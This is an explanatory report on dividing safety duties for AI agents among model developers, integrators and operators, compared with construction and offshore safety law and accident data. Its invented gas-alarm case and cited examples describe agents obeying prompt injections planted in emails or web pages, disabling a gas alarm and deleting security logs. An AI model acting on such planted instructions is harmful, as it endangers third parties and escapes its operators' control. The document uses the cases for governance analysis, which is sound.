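# Allocating safety accountability among model developers, integrators and operators of AI agents

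## Who builds and runs an AI agent, and what does it mean to be accountable for it?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions towards a goal through tools, with limited human supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent that manages a building's heating might read tenants' messages, check the boiler's readings, order a part and book an engineer, turning to a person only when it gets stuck. Usually more than one firm is involved. A model developer trains the underlying model, an integrator builds the agent on it, and an operator uses the agent in its own business. Lawmakers and these firms are still working out which firms must prevent the agent's failures, and which must answer and pay for the failures that happen anyway.

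### The parts of an agent

A model on its own only produces output, mostly text. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an expense claim, where the company's model Claude can read a photographed receipt but cannot file it without tools. To act, a model needs a layer of ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps its place in a task and produces effects outside itself. In a typical cycle, the harness sends the model a description of the task and the available tools, and the model returns a proposed action, such as a command to a thermostat. The harness checks the proposal against whatever rules its builders wrote, carries it out and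 passes the result back to the model, which proposes the next step.

The damage a bad proposal can do depends largely on the agent's permissions and on human approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is its freedom to choose the steps, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people supervise it. An agent that can read a database but not change it has a small action-space, however freely it plans.

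Approval steps limit an agent's autonomy. One of IMDA's case studies is CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese company Tencent. CodeBuddy can read files without approval but needs a person's approval to edit them. That approval expires at the end of the session, whereas approval for a system command can be permanent for that command or project. Tencent built these steps, but users and their organisations can loosen or tighten the defaults, and so help decide how often a person must approve an action.

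Most other parts have a similarly mixed origin:

| Part | What it does | Who normally supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Interprets the input and proposes the next step | Model developer |
| Instructions | Set the agent's role, task and limits | Integrator writes the standing instructions; operator adds goals and house rules |
| Tools | Connect the agent to email, databases, payments or devices | Tool suppliers; integrator selects and connects them |
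| Permissions | Fix which systems the agent can see or change | Integrator designs the options; operator grants access to its own systems |
| Human approval steps | Hold an action until a person agrees | Integrator builds them; operator sets them and provides the people |
| Logs | Record what the agent did | Integrator builds them; operator keeps and reads them |

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Consumer products tended to come with safeguards already in place, but platforms on which businesses build their own agents, such as those of Zapier and Salesforce, generally offered safeguards as modules that customers could choose to add.

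### The parties and their names

The model developer trains and supplies the underlying model. The integrator builds an agent on a model by adding tools, instructions, permissions and safeguards. The operator is the person or organisation that puts the agent to use under its own authority. A tool supplier provides a service or connector that the agent uses, possibly without knowing that any agent uses it. An affected third party is someone, such as a tenant or a patient, who suffers the effects of the agent's actions but had no part in producing them. Where software controls machinery, *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of AI in robots and other physical systems, adds hardware manufacturers and maintenance providers.

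The European Union's AI Act (2024) uses different names for these roles. A "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority for purposes that aren't private. The model developer is therefore the provider of a general-purpose model, the integrator is usually the provider of an AI system, and the operator is the deployer. The Act also uses the word "operator", but more broadly, to cover both providers and deployers, according to the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find the Act's vocabulary unhelpful and call the integrator the "deployer" and the operator the "user".

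Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the firms supplying an agent's tools often count as neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, although the agent's abilities and risks depend heavily on those tools.

Most agents on the market involve several firms. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined relied on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Only the leading American AI companies and Chinese developers used their own models.

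One company can still fill several roles. OpenAI trains the model behind its ChatGPT Agent, builds the agent and hosts the virtual computer it uses. The customer mainly sets the task and approves sensitive steps. By contrast, HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, runs its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models, and its business customers fill in the prompt templates and choose which actions need approval. These customers are operators doing part of an integrator's job. Staufer and colleagues call the finished agent a joint product, in which neither the platform nor the business fully controls or sees what the other contributed. PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's case studies, combines the roles in-house. One of its teams builds a report-drafting agent that the firm's own staff use.

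A firm can count as the provider without writing any code. According to RTR, an Austrian regulator, a company that commissions an AI system and markets it under its own name is the provider. An operator can also become the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the current text of that part of the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a "high-risk" system (one in a category with especially strict rules) takes on the provider's obligations. A firm's role depends on what it does with a particular agent and may change over the agent's life.

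### Duty, liability, accountability and blame

People use "responsibility" for at least four things, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another without notice.

A safety duty is an obligation to take precautions before any harm occurs, and an authority can enforce it even if no accident happens. Liability is the obligation to pay for harm that has happened. Accountability for safety means having to explain what happened, correct it and bear the consequences. Moral blame is the judgement that someone acted wrongly and deserves reproach.

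The EU already sets out duties and liability in separate laws, which *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) compares. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to competent people. The revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers.

A party can have any one of the four without another:

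- An operator that skips a compulsory check has broken a safety duty, but it has no liability if nobody comes to harm.
- A manufacturer can be liable without blame, because some rules make it pay for a defective product however careful it was.
- A newly appointed director can be accountable without blame, because the job includes explaining and correcting failures that began under a predecessor.
- A passer-by who notices a danger and tells no one may deserve blame without having a safety duty, since the law does not oblige everybody to step in.

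Liability without blame is an ordinary part of the law, though many people find it unfair at first. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) sets out the American rules. Under negligence, a court asks whether the defendant used reasonable care. Under strict product liability, the court usually disregards how careful the manufacturer was. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for what an employee did within the job because of their relationship, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

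*Deviant Machines* (2026) argues that the software itself can be responsible only in a thin sense. The model is accountable under a definition that the philosophers Floridi and Sanders proposed in 2004, but it has no duty to prevent harm and deserves no blame, since it controls none of the conditions that produced its conduct. Any safety measure "aimed at the model" is therefore a duty of the developer. Under the fuller definition of accountability given above, the model is not accountable even in the thin sense, because it cannot pay money or lose a licence, so a person or an organisation has to be accountable for it.

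### An invented case: the gas alarm

Suppose a property company lets flats in several buildings and runs an AI agent for maintenance. The company is the operator. A software firm, the integrator, built the agent on a model it buys from a model developer. The agent can access the company's mailbox and, through a tool supplier's connector, the buildings' control system.

One evening a heating supplier emails about a boiler service. One line of the email states that gas detection in the boiler room must be off before the visit. The email starts the agent automatically. The model treats the line as an instruction and proposes the command to turn the detection off, and the harness sends it. No person sees any of this. Two nights later a pipe fitting fails for reasons unrelated to the agent. Gas escapes, the alarm stays silent, and a tenant is seriously injured. Medical care, lost earnings and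 other losses total 500,000 euros.

The parties did and knew the following:

- The model developer trained the model to resist instructions hidden in emails, and published test results in which some of these attacks still succeeded. It did not know that anyone had connected the model to gas alarms.
- The integrator had read those results. It instructed the agent to take orders only from the property company's staff, and it built an approval step for safety equipment that customers can switch on. A single permission covers every device in the control system, radiators and alarms alike. The integrator did not know which devices this customer's buildings contained.
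- The operator knew that the gas alarms were on the control system. It gave the agent access to the whole system and left the approval step off, because requests for approval slowed the work down. Nobody at the company knew that text in an email could steer the agent.
- The tool supplier's connector passes on any command that comes with a valid password. It identifies devices by number and does not mark the ones that protect life. The supplier did not know that an AI agent was sending the commands.
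- The heating supplier's account sent the email. Who wrote the line, and whether it was a mistake or an attack, remains unknown.
- The tenant had a lease with the property company, no contract with any of the other firms, and no idea that the agent existed.

The accident is fictional, but it relies on weaknesses that real agents have. One is "prompt injection", in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will process. Anthropic describes an email that tells an agent to forward its user's last ten messages to a stranger, and acknowledges that its own layers of defence don't guarantee protection. Staufer and colleagues report that researchers found in 2025 that Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, could execute text on a malicious web page as a command. Six of the 30 agents in their index can start a task in response to an event such as a new email and run it without human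 involvement.

Over-broad permissions are also a familiar concern. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, describes a scenario in which an agent for installing software updates also deletes security logs. A user without the proper authority slips the request into an ordinary instruction, and the agent's permissions allow it. This scenario is hypothetical, like the gas alarm, and most recorded incidents involve data rather than physical safety devices. But IMDA lists controlling devices among the ordinary uses of an agent's tools, and an alarm on a building's control system is such a device.

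### A risk that belongs to no one

Before the accident, the developer knew that hidden instructions sometimes work, the integrator knew how far the permission reached, and the operator knew that gas alarms were connected to the system. Anyone who knew all three things would probably have seen the danger. Reed and colleagues observe that, in AI supply chains generally, no single actor has the complete picture. Each firm could also suppose, with some reason, that the precaution was somebody else's job. The developer could leave it to those who chose the tools, the integrator to the customer who could switch on approvals, and the operator to the specialists who had sold it a finished product.

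Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", citing Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 article on accountability in computing. Agents make the problem worse in one respect. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent's architecture can hide what caused a particular action, so the firms may be unable to establish whose contribution mattered.

If the law makes one party responsible for everything, that party must answer for things it could neither know nor control. Making everyone responsible in general terms lets each firm assume that another has dealt with the risk, and there may be harms for which no one can fairly be held responsible. How should the law divide duties among the developer, integrator and operator so that each serious risk belongs to someone who can act on it?

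Construction is a natural place to look for an answer because a building project also involves many firms, each with part of the knowledge and control, and one firm's mistake can injure people who work for another firm or for none of them. Construction law in several countries names duty holders, parties whose role in the project gives them stated safety duties that apply before anyone gets hurt. These laws have existed long enough for the idea to be checked against accident records.

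## How does construction and industrial safety law decide who is responsible?

On a large building site, scaffolders, roofers, electricians and crane drivers usually work for different employers. If the law obliges each employer to protect only its own staff, then when a roofer falls through a hole that another firm's workers cut, both employers can claim to have met their obligations. *Prevention Through Design*, by Martínez Aires, Rubio Gámez and Gibb, lists the number of firms and trades on one site among the factors that make construction risks hard to manage, along with heavy subcontracting, high worker turnover and the uniqueness of every building project.

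Some hazards are also created at the design stage, long before anyone arrives on site. An architect who puts air-conditioning equipment on a roof commits people to working at height for as long as the equipment stays there. The firms that later send them up can add a barrier or a harness, but they can't easily move the equipment. In the gas alarm case, the integrator made a similar early decision when it built a single permission covering both radiators and alarms.

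The preamble to *Council Directive 92/57/EEC* (1992), the basis of European law on site safety, gives two reasons for acting. Poor design, organisation or planning before work began had, it says, played a role in more than half of the accidents on construction sites in the Community, and poor coordination between firms might cause many accidents. The Council of the European Communities cited no study for the figure, and a design choice can play a role in an accident without being its main cause. But the claim about design and planning explains why the directive puts duties on people who may never set foot on the site.

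### The European directive: a client and two coordinators

The directive starts with the client, the person or organisation for whom the project is carried out. The client may have a project supervisor, who acts on its behalf and is responsible for designing the project, carrying it out or supervising the work. If more than one contractor is present, the client or the project supervisor must appoint safety and health coordinators for both the preparation and execution stages.

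The preparation coordinator's job is to bring safety into decisions about the design, the order of the work and the time allowed for it. The coordinator also produces a safety and health plan, which sets the rules for the site and includes specific measures for particularly dangerous work, such as work near high-voltage lines. A second document, the file, holds safety information for people who will work on the structure later.

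Once building starts, the execution coordinator organises cooperation between employers, including those who work on the same site at different times. The coordinator keeps the plan and file up to date, arranges checks on working procedures and keeps unauthorised people out. Employers must take the coordinator's directions into account.

Under Article 7 of the Council of the European Communities' directive, a client or project supervisor who appoints a coordinator remains responsible, and employers keep their own duties. Without that rule, a client could hire a cheap coordinator with no influence and consider its safety duties met. *Directive 92/57/EEC*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes the result as a chain of responsibility linking all the parties.

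Martínez Aires and colleagues call the directive the first legislation to explicitly impose particular duties on designers. Until then, designers in many countries had some responsibilities under general law. Member states had to write the directive into national law by the end of 1993, but several were late, including Spain, which did so in 1997.

### Britain's version, role by role

Britain first implemented the directive through regulations in 1994 and has replaced them twice since. The current version is *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* (UK Government, 2015), which the industry calls CDM 2015. It remains in force although Britain has left the EU. The table sets out the roles on a project with more than one contractor.

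| Role | What it must do | What it must pass on, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Allow enough time and money; appoint the principal designer and principal contractor in writing; take reasonable steps to ensure that both do their jobs | What it knows or can reasonably find out about the site and its hazards, to every designer and contractor it appoints or considers; the safety file, to anyone who needs it later and to the next owner |
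| Designer | Eliminate foreseeable risks; if that is impossible, reduce or control them | Remaining risks, to the principal designer and into the file; enough about the design for the client, other designers and contractors to meet their own duties |
| Principal designer | Plan and coordinate safety before building starts; ensure that designers comply; prepare the file | Site information, to designers and contractors; everything relevant to the site plan, to the principal contractor; the finished file, to the client |
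| Principal contractor | Plan and coordinate safety during building; draw up the construction phase plan; control access; consult workers | Site rules and hazards, to workers at their induction; changes and other material for the file, to the principal designer |
| Contractor | Plan, manage and monitor its own work; follow the plan and the coordinators' directions | Risks, instructions and emergency procedures, to the workers under its control |
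| Worker | Take care of themselves and others; cooperate | Anything likely to endanger people, to whoever controls the work |

Many of these duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable". In British law, this lets a firm leave out a precaution only if the cost, time or trouble is grossly out of proportion to the risk. Other duties, such as the client's duty to make the two appointments, have no such qualification.

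The roles depend on what people do, whatever their job title. *Managing health and safety in construction* (2015), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), counts anyone who selects a product for use in construction as a designer, along with any client that gets involved in the design. A public body may also take on a designer's duties, for example by demanding a flat roof without edge protection when no planning law or policy supports that demand. One organisation can hold several roles if it is competent in each.

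Clients have duties because they control the money, the timetable and the appointments. HSE does not expect them to understand construction, and most do not have to manage the work. But a client that allows four months for a six-month job makes the site more dangerous, however careful its contractors are. A client that makes no appointment must perform the missing role itself. Householders are an exception, since their duties normally pass to the contractor or principal contractor.

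The principal designer must be a designer with control over the pre-construction phase. The previous regulations, from 2007, gave somewhat different tasks to a "CDM co-ordinator", who did not have to be a designer. Control matters because a coordinator without it can only make requests. *Principal designer role*, guidance from the Institution of Civil Engineers, warns that a principal designer appointed late will find it hard to reverse key decisions.

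Designs often come from abroad, where British regulators have little power. If the person who commissions such a design is established in Great Britain, that person must ensure that it meets the designer's duties. Otherwise the client must do so, unless the client is a householder. A country whose businesses build agents on foreign models faces much the same difficulty.

### One hazard, from drawing to site

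An architect designing a warehouse might use roof lights to bring in daylight from above, but some types will not bear a person's weight. *Industry guidance for principal designers* (2015), from the Construction Industry Training Board (CITB), puts fragile roof lights on its "red list" of things to eliminate from a project where possible. The architect can remove the hazard by specifying a stronger type or putting the windows in the walls, so that nobody further down the chain needs a warning about it.

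If the architect has a good reason to keep a fragile type of rooflight, the next step is to reduce the risk, perhaps with permanent guards around each one. The architect must also tell the principal designer about the remaining danger, and might mark it on the drawings. The principal designer should question the choice before accepting it. CITB advises principal designers to challenge designers' decisions and assumptions even without technical knowledge of every aspect of the design.

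The principal designer then passes the warning to the principal contractor. HSE wants such information to focus on significant risks, especially unusual ones a contractor might miss. A warning about a roof light is easy to overlook in a long document that also covers routine hazards such as wet floors.

The principal contractor decides what precautions the site will take in response to the warning. The construction phase plan might ban walking on the roof except on staging and require nets underneath before the roofers start. The principal contractor has to fit these precautions into several firms' timetables and explain the rules at the site induction. Each contractor instructs and supervises its own workers, and a worker who finds a cover missing must report it.

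When the building is finished, details of the roof lights go into the health and safety file, which the client normally keeps for the life of the building. Ten years later, the owner may want solar panels fitted by installers who have never met the architect. Roof lights can be hard to see in some light or under a coat of paint. According to HSE's *Fragile surfaces*, falls through fragile surfaces account for 22% of deaths from falls from height in construction, and small, short maintenance and cleaning jobs are over-represented in the injury figures.

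The chain failed in a case prosecuted in 2026. HSE's *CCTV footage captures harrowing moment worker falls through roof* (2026) describes how a 26-year-old scaffolder stepped on a skylight at a warehouse in Keighley, Yorkshire, and fell more than six metres to a concrete floor. He broke an arm and a leg and injured his head. He was putting up edge protection, itself a safety measure. The skylights were almost invisible, and he did not know any part of the roof was fragile.

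The principal contractor, STM360, pleaded guilty to failing in its duties for the construction phase and was fined £53,300. The worker's employer, Clover Access Systems, pleaded guilty to breaching its own duties as a contractor and was fined £26,000. HSE found that both had failed to plan, manage and monitor the same work. Because each had a separate duty, neither could avoid liability by arguing that the other was responsible for the roof.

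### Australia: the same duty for several parties

Australian law relies less on a fixed list of construction roles. The model Work Health and Safety Act of 2011, which every state and territory except Victoria has adopted, gives the main duty to any "person conducting a business or undertaking", who must protect its own workers and any other workers whose activities it influences or directs. On the warehouse roof, the owner, the builder and the scaffolding firm could all owe this duty to the same scaffolder at the same time.

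Under the Act, more than one person can hold the same duty. Each must meet it to the extent that they have the capacity to influence and control the matter, even if a contract claims to remove that capacity. The scaffolding firm might have to provide harnesses and training, while the builder, who controls the order of work, might have to make sure nets go up first. The owner may only need to hand over the drawings and ask sensible questions.

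Overlapping duties could again leave each firm waiting for another to act. The Act therefore requires everyone with a duty over the same matter to consult, cooperate and coordinate with the others, so far as is reasonably practicable.

Designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers have their own duties, including providing safety information. On construction projects, the designer must give whoever commissioned the design a written report on the hazards specific to that design. Projects worth 250,000 Australian dollars or more have a principal contractor.

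The Australian approach works well for firms that don't fit a standard role, because it bases responsibility on what each can influence, but it is less definite. A British principal contractor knows from its appointment that it must write the site plan, while an Australian firm may have to judge how far its influence goes, and a court may later disagree.

### The United States: four kinds of employer

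When several employers share a worksite, American inspectors determine whom they may cite, or formally accuse of a violation, by each employer's relation to a particular hazard. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets out this approach in its *Multi-Employer Citation Policy* (1999), an instruction that applies in all industries. The policy only clarifies when inspectors should enforce existing duties against more than one employer, and creates no new duties.

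- The **creating employer** caused the hazard, for instance by leaving a hole in a roof uncovered. Inspectors can cite it even if only other firms' workers are in danger.
- The **exposing employer** has workers who face the hazard. If it cannot fix the problem itself, it must ask a firm that can, warn its workers and protect them in some other way.
- The **correcting employer** has the job of dealing with the hazard, as when a carpentry firm maintains all the guardrails on a site.
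- The **controlling employer** has general supervisory authority over the site and can correct violations or make others do so.

An employer can have more than one of these roles. Inspectors first determine the role, then whether the employer did enough for an employer in that role. Two of OSHA's examples concern subcontractors who asked for a hazard to be fixed, without success. In one, inspectors can cite a subcontractor whose workers were cleaning around an unguarded hole. It requested guardrails, the plant's operator refused, and the subcontractor continued the work without giving its workers fall protection. In the other, inspectors should not cite a subcontractor whose workers faced uncovered steel bars beside a ramp. It asked the general contractor several times to cover the bars and meanwhile sent its workers by a route that avoided most of them.

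A controlling employer must take reasonable care to prevent and detect violations, but this duty is less strict than the one it owes its own employees. It does not have to inspect as often as the specialist it hired or know as much about the trade. How closely it must watch depends on the size and pace of the project and on the specialist's safety record. In one example, a general contractor repeatedly points out a painter's fall-protection violations but does nothing more. Inspectors can cite the contractor because it found the violations and had no effective way of making the painter comply.

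Control depends on the facts as well as the wording of a contract. A construction manager whose contract denies it any authority over safety is still a controlling employer if it decides whether one firm must start work before another has put up the guardrails.

Contractors still resist the policy. Bloomberg Law's *Eleventh Circuit Keeps Multi-Employer OSHA Roofing Citation* (2026) reports that the contractor FAMA argued that responsibility for subcontractors would be too expensive and that FAMA did not directly control the workers. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the citations in February 2026.

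The American scheme applies to hazards that already exist on a site. None of its four categories is aimed at designers, so an architect who specifies a fragile roof light would normally fall outside it. The scheme also does not require anyone to appoint a coordinator.

### Offshore: one duty holder and a written argument

British offshore law changed after explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen, which reported in 1990, concluded that the disaster probably happened because information about a missing safety valve had not reached the night shift. Contractors had removed the valve from a pump for maintenance and closed the opening with a temporary cover. When the other pump failed, the night shift tried to start the one without its valve, and gas escaped and ignited.

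The platform had a permit system meant to prevent that. Cullen found that people did not follow it properly, and that the operator's management and the government's inspections had failed to detect this. Compliance with detailed equipment rules could not show whether a particular platform, with its own layout and contractors, was safe as a whole.

Cullen recommended a "safety case", which is a written argument, with evidence, that a particular installation is safe enough to operate. A similar idea already existed for hazardous plants on land. Regulations of 1992 made safety cases compulsory offshore, and later versions have kept the requirement. One duty holder has to produce the safety case, which is the operator for a production platform and usually the owner for a mobile drilling rig.

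The duty holder must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, assess the risks and show that its measures control them. It must also show that its management system is adequate, including how it manages contractors. The installation may not operate until the regulator has examined and accepted the safety case. After that, the duty holder must follow the procedures in the safety case, revise it when things change and review it thoroughly at least every five years.

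The safety case requires the operator to show beforehand that its operation is safe, whereas normally an inspector has to find something wrong. Because a single organisation must explain how all the parts of the operation work together, it has a strong reason to find out what its contractors are doing.

The method is demanding for both sides. A duty holder can produce a thick document that few people on the platform use, and the regulator needs enough expertise to tell a sound argument from one that is only well written. The method also suits an installation with one obvious operator better than a product that thousands of businesses use for different purposes.

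### Grenfell Tower and the Building Safety Act

On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire spread to the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the building in combustible cladding and insulation. The project involved a landlord's management organisation as client, an architect, a main contractor, a cladding subcontractor, fire engineers and several manufacturers.

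The public inquiry's final report, published in 2024, found that everyone involved in choosing the materials for the outer wall thought someone else was responsible for the materials' safety. The fire engineers never completed their fire safety strategy for the refurbished building, and nobody made sure they did. The inquiry also found that some manufacturers had misled the market about how their products behaved in fire, so clearer roles alone might not have prevented the disaster.

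Britain already had named construction roles at the time, but they had a different purpose. Under CDM, a designer must consider people who build, maintain or clean a structure, people the construction work may affect, and people who use the finished structure as a workplace. These groups do not include tenants living in a finished block of flats. The building regulations set fire standards to protect them, but did not make one designer answerable for the whole design or one contractor for all the building work.

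Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer and former chair of the Health and Safety Executive, reviewed building regulations and fire safety for the government. She reported in 2018 that unclear roles and responsibilities were among the system's main failings, and recommended duty holders modelled on those in the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations. The Building Safety Act 2022 allowed this, and regulations made in 2023 added the roles to England's building regulations. *Dutyholders in the construction industry*, an article in the industry reference work Designing Buildings, lists them as client, designer, contractor, principal designer and principal contractor.

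The roles have the same names as in CDM, but their duties concern whether the finished building will comply with the building regulations, including those on fire. According to Designing Buildings, one designer must now sign off all the design work and one contractor all the building work. A firm that is principal designer under CDM is not automatically principal designer under the building regulations.

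For "higher-risk" residential buildings, generally those at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall, the Act also requires the regulator to approve the design before construction starts and the completed work before people move in. Once the building is occupied, an "accountable person", usually the owner or whoever must repair the common parts, must manage the risks of fire and structural failure. If there are several, one is the principal accountable person and must prepare a safety case report. The Act thus combines the named roles used in construction with the written safety argument used offshore, and it keeps someone responsible for safety for as long as people live in the building.

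### What the regimes share

Under all these regimes, a party's duties depend on what it does or controls, and several parties can have duties over the same hazard. Even offshore, where a single duty holder writes the safety case, contractors and other employers still have their own duties.

Most of the regimes also require someone to look at the whole job. In Europe and Britain, this is an appointed coordinator. Offshore, it is the duty holder. In Australia, it is the principal contractor on larger projects, and the duty to consult covers the rest. The closest equivalent in the American policy is the controlling employer, but that role depends on authority a firm already has, and the policy doesn't require anyone to create that authority.

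Duties to pass on information are strongest in Britain and Australia, where they begin with the design. In the gas alarm case, a rule like CDM's would have required the property company to tell the integrator that gas alarms were on the control system. The integrator would have had to warn the company that the agent's single permission covered the alarms, and that hidden instructions in an email could make the agent use that permission.

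Tests of competence vary more. The European directive sets none for coordinators. Under CDM, designers and contractors must not accept work for which they lack the skills, knowledge and experience, and whoever appoints them must take reasonable steps to check that they have these. An organisation also needs what HSE calls organisational capability, meaning suitable safety policies and the people and resources to carry them out. HSE wants these checks to match the project's risks and warns that excessive paperwork distracts people from managing those risks.

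Competence has been hard to define in practice, particularly for principal designers. Designing Buildings' *CDM 2015 principal designer duties* reports that HSE's second review of the 2015 Regulations recommended no change to the law, but that HSE planned clearer guidance on principal designers' competence and clients' duties.

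## Did naming duty holders reduce accidents?

Researchers have not found a clear fall in accidents after countries gave safety duties to clients, designers and coordinators, but most of their data could not have revealed one. Methods of recording accidents changed over the same years, construction went through booms and slumps, and most of western Europe adopted similar laws within a few years, which left few places without such laws for comparison.

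### What a good test would need

An ideal test would apply the law to a random selection of building sites and not to the rest. Parliaments don't introduce laws this way, so researchers have to use other methods. In *Interventions to prevent injuries in construction workers*, van der Molen, Lehtola and colleagues (2012) accept two alternatives. In a controlled before-and-after study, researchers measure injuries before and after a change, both among the people it affects and in a comparison group. An interrupted time series has no comparison group, but it needs at least three measurements before the change and three after, and the change must happen at a clearly defined time. The earlier measurements show whether the injury rate was already rising or falling.

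People have to record accidents in the same way throughout the study. If a new form makes reporting easier, the recorded rate can rise while sites become safer. The study also has to run long enough to distinguish a lasting change from an unusual year.

*Enterprise size and risk of hospital treated injuries among manual construction workers*, the plan for a Danish study, comes close to this standard. On 1 July 2002, Denmark stopped requiring firms with five to nine employees to have a safety organisation, so slightly larger firms provide a natural comparison. The researchers planned to count hospital-treated injuries, a measure that does not depend on employers' willingness to report them.

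National totals fall far short of this, but people often cite them as proof. The trade magazine HSM credits the British regulations with "a great part" in reducing construction deaths from 100 in 1991–92 to 30 in 2016–17. The latest figure is 25, according to Construction Enquirer's *Construction site deaths fall to 25* (2026). The first version of the regulations took effect in 1995, so HSM's comparison starts about three years before the law did. The comparison also doesn't adjust for changes in the size of the workforce, and equipment and working methods changed over the same period.

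Accident totals can mislead because they fall when fewer people are working. *The Risk Factor of Age in Construction Accidents* attributes the drop in the number of Spanish construction accidents mainly to the economic crisis that began in 2008, which hit construction harder than any other sector. Accident rates, which divide accidents by the number of workers, avoid only part of this problem, because a boom brings in inexperienced workers and tends to push the rate up as well.

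### Fifteen countries, 1995 to 2005

Martínez Aires and colleagues compared construction accident rates in the 15 countries that belonged to the EU before 2004. They used figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, for accidents that kept someone off work for more than three days. Across the 15 countries, the rate fell by a third between 1995 and 2005, from 9,080 to 6,069 accidents per 100,000 workers. Eleven countries had a lower rate at the end of the period than when their national version of the directive took effect.

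The results for individual countries vary widely:

| Country | Year of national law | Rate in 1995 | Rate in year of law | Rate in 2005 | Change since law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 1996 | 8,919 | 9,061 | 3,112 | −66% |
| Belgium | 1999 | 10,488 | 9,508 | 5,510 | −42% |
| Germany | 1998 | 11,102 | 9,810 | 6,136 | −37% |
| Austria | 1999 | 11,095 | 6,311 | 4,671 | −26% |
| United Kingdom | 1995 | 2,885 | 2,885 | 2,382 | −17% |
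| Spain | 1997 | 12,681 | 12,870 | 11,166 | −13% |
| Denmark | 1994 | 3,904 | No figure; change is from 1995 | 4,264 | +9% |
| Sweden | 1995 | 1,237 | 1,237 | 1,751 | +42% |
| Ireland | 1995 | 1,337 | 1,337 | 2,560 | +91% |

Austria's accident rate fell by more than half over the decade, but about three quarters of that fall came before the 1999 law. The steepest drop, from 11,095 to 7,851, happened between 1995 and 1996.

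Countries adopted their laws in different years, which allows a rough comparison. Germany, Austria and Belgium had no national law until 1998 or 1999, yet their accident rates fell by 10%, 37% and 17% between 1995 and 1997. Over the same two years, among the nine other countries that had a law by the end of 1995, the rate fell in four, by at most 13%, and rose in five. Two years is a short time, and the three late adopters had more room for improvement because they started from high rates. Still, rates could fall quickly without the law, so a fall after a country adopted it may have had other causes.

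Martínez Aires and colleagues could not examine trends from before the directive because no harmonised European figures existed for that period. They also point out that enforcement of a law may not start on the date it takes effect.

Countries also record accidents differently, which makes comparing them even harder. Spain's rate in 1995 was ten times Sweden's, and it is hard to believe that Spanish sites were ten times as dangerous. Ten of the countries, including Spain, took their figures mainly from reports to accident insurers. Denmark, Ireland, Sweden and the United Kingdom relied on universal social security systems, and the Netherlands used a population survey for non-fatal accidents. Those five countries had the five lowest rates in 1995. Injured workers who need a report to claim insurance have a strong reason to make sure someone files one, so differences in reporting probably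 explain at least part of the gap.

Some countries registered accidents after one day's absence from work and others only after more than three. Ireland and the United Kingdom could not supply figures for road accidents at work. Countries also counted deaths differently. The Netherlands counted a death as a work accident only if the victim died the same day, while Germany allowed 30 days and Spain 18 months. Eurostat adjusts for some of these differences but says comparable figures are still difficult to obtain.

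Recording also changed within countries. Sweden's rate jumped from 1,237 in 1995 to 2,150 in 1996 because the authorities changed how they collected data. The rate rose if measured from 1995 but fell by 19% if measured from 1996, so whether naming duty holders appears to have worked there depends on the starting year. Ireland's safety authority told the researchers that its methods had also changed, and that a construction boom had brought in many inexperienced workers. Dutch figures more than doubled in 2005 after a change of method, so the researchers used the 2004 figure instead.

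Martínez Aires and colleagues call the overall trend positive but find "no evidence of the specific success" of the directive. That is a fair reading, because their figures don't show whether the directive reduced accidents or European construction became safer that decade for other reasons.

### Sweden's second attempt

In 2006 the European Commission asked Sweden to clarify who was responsible for coordinating safety during planning and building, and Sweden introduced new roles and responsibilities in 2009. *A Post-Analysis of the Introduction of the EU Directive 92/57/EEC* (2022), by researchers at Luleå University of Technology, covered twelve subtrades of construction and civil engineering from 2009 to 2016 and counted every reported accident that led to at least a day's absence.

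The researchers looked at subtrades because coordination might matter most on large projects with long chains of subcontractors, and industry-wide figures could hide that effect. Accident rates rose in nine of the twelve subtrades and fell in plastering, road building and water projects. The sharpest increases were in subtrades where one might expect such large projects: railway construction, where the rate went from about 4 to nearly 23 accidents per 1,000 employees, and bridge and tunnel construction, where it went from about 5 to 24.

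But reporting became easier and more worthwhile halfway through the period. From December 2011, employers could report injuries online instead of posting a paper form. From April 2012, injured workers were entitled to compensation from the first day of absence. Both changes would bring more minor injuries into the records, and short absences became more common relative to long ones in almost every subtrade. In demolition, accidents causing more than 14 days' absence fell by more than half, from 10.77 to 4.77 per 1,000 employees, although the overall accident rate rose.

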